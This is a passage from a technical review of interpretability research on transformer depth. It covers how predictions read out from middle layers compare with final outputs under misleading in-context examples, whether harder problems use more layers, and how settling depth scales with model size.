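A prediction can also be right in the middle of the network and wrong at the end. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this by giving language models examples with wrong labels. In a toy version of the task, the prompt might label "tomato" and "garlic" as "sport" and then ask about "beet". Within each prompt, all examples of a class had the same wrong label.

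"Overthinking the Truth" tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, using the plain logit lens and up to 40 examples per prompt. Accuracy developed similarly in the early layers whether the examples were correct or incorrect, then split at what the paper calls a critical layer. After it, correct examples tended to raise accuracy and incorrect ones tended to lower it. In EleutherAI's 28-layer GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B.

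To compensate for some of the plain lens's bias, the researchers counted an answer in a two-label task as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. Always giving "positive" too much probability would therefore not raise a readout's accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the full model and for a readout from a middle layer.

| Model | Layer read | Wrong examples: full model | Wrong examples: middle layer | Correct examples: full model | Correct examples: middle layer |
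|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The gain with wrong examples is large for GPT-J but only 2.6 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither of the smaller two gains is clear evidence by itself. But the effect also appears in Llama-2-7B, where the readout at layer 19 was more accurate than the full model on all 14 datasets.

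Further experiments traced much of the cause to the late attention heads. In GPT-J, switching off only those heads raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.6%, almost as high as removing the late layers entirely did, while switching off only the late feed-forward networks raised it to just 38.0%. The researchers used the toy task to find five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Switching off these five, about 1% of all the heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts. Switching off random heads had little effect. These results are stronger evidence than the lens curves because they come from the model's real output.

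GPT-J's middle layers seem to draw on what the label words normally mean, and later layers give more weight to the pattern in the prompt. One experiment tested whether the model had simply learned a new meaning for each label by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film review task. Middle-layer accuracy was above chance with the real words but not with the letters.

The final answer is wrong as a classification, but the late layers improve it as a prediction of how the text continues, which is what a language model is trained to make. If every vegetable so far has been labeled a sport, the next one probably will be too.

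Belrose and colleagues replicated the pattern in 2023 using the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, but the effect was modest. On SICK, a sentence-pair dataset with three possible answers, chance is about 0.33, and accuracy with wrong examples peaked at no more than about 0.45. Still, the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so the lens itself is less likely to have produced the better early answers.

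*Safe and Efficient In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same peak at an intermediate layer on its own tasks. It uses this finding to stop the computation early, and takes the model's performance without any examples as the safe baseline.

### Whether harder problems take more layers

If easy words settle before difficult ones, harder problems might also need more layers, but the evidence is divided. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no such effect in its main experiments, which used Llama 3.1. The paper also includes supplementary tests on Qwen 3.

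Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a strong effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions barely affected the computation at later positions. The plain lens's readouts began to approach the final output at about the depth where the effects weakened. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. Most of these results come from ten school mathematics problems.

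To compare problems of different difficulty, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

$$\text{depth score}=\frac{\sum_s s\,I_s}{\sum_s I_s} .$$

Here $I_s$ is the effect of skipping layer $s$ on the later layers' updates at future positions. The score stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across MQuAKE questions that required different numbers of reasoning steps. A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced individual hidden states with an average state to find how deep into the network they still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model computed the steps one after another through its layers, the numbers for later steps should have mattered until later layers.

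*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found no increase in effective depth for harder tasks or for models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, from April 2026, reached a partly different conclusion using the family stories described earlier. To answer correctly, the model must combine between 2 and 10 relationships, with 100 stories for each number, and the answer is always a single token. In most of the smaller models, the plain lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of the number of relationships. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for stories with fewer relationships.

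Some of that difference could come from the models' final accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line from zero at layer 20 to its final value at layer 28, which is 80% on easy stories and 20% on hard ones. It passes 10% at layer 21 for the easy stories and at layer 24 for the hard ones, although both start and finish rising at the same layers. With only 100 stories per length, it is hard to tell whether accuracy starts rising later or just rises more slowly.

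The study's patching experiments don't depend on decoding the middle layers. The researchers changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original hidden state at one layer and position to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the changed relationship generally spread beyond its own position at an earlier layer. It also reached the final position earlier on average in the simplest stories, but not in stories with more varied relationships. The model may thus use more layers on harder stories by starting sooner, in which case the layer at which the answer settles would not fully reflect the extra computation.

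The researchers suggest that the earlier studies missed these differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. If one token in an answer of 50 needed ten more layers, the average would rise by only 0.2 layers. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues can also hardly detect extra computation on the current token in the second half of the network, because it measures effects on future positions, where that half has little influence. Both sets of results could therefore be correct for what they measured.

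The effect was clearer after training on the task. The April 2026 study trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which adds small trainable updates to the attention weights. After full training, lens accuracy rose at later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models. After LoRA training, it rose at similar depths for stories of every length, although patching showed that harder stories still used more layers to combine information.

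Full training raised GPT2-XL's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text from 14.2 to over 1,000, compared with 14.5 after LoRA training on the same mix of stories. The fully trained models also did worse on stories longer than those in training, while the LoRA models did well on them. The researchers suggest that a general language model needs some layers for ordinary language processing, which limits how many it can use for a hard problem.

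### Whether deeper models settle proportionally later

If a deeper model spreads the same computation as a shallower one over more layers, a prediction should settle at about the same fraction of the depth in both. Csordás and colleagues tested this idea by fitting linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower Qwen model to those of an independently trained deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If settling follows the same rule, a prediction that settles at layer 21 in a 28-layer model should settle at about layer 27 in a 36-layer model.

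*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* likewise found that the fraction of layers a model effectively uses stays roughly constant as models grow. The family stories give some support, since answers of the right kind became readable at similar relative depths within each model family. None of these studies measured the layer at which predictions settle over a large corpus for several sizes of the same language model.

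Despite these results, the extra layers may still be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally scored higher among 132 models on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for other measures of size. More layers could allow smaller and more precise adjustments without adding new kinds of computation.

Protein models, which are transformers that process sequences of amino acids instead of words, offer some evidence against strict proportionality. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to several sizes of ESM2, a family trained to restore masked amino acids. Agreement with the model's final top prediction increased towards the output in all of them, but in the larger versions the biggest gains came in the last layers. Predictions in larger ESM2 models therefore seem to settle relatively later. This may not carry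 over to text, because ESM2 uses the context on both sides of each gap and has a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens, while a language model predicts the next token from the preceding text and has a vocabulary of tens of thousands.
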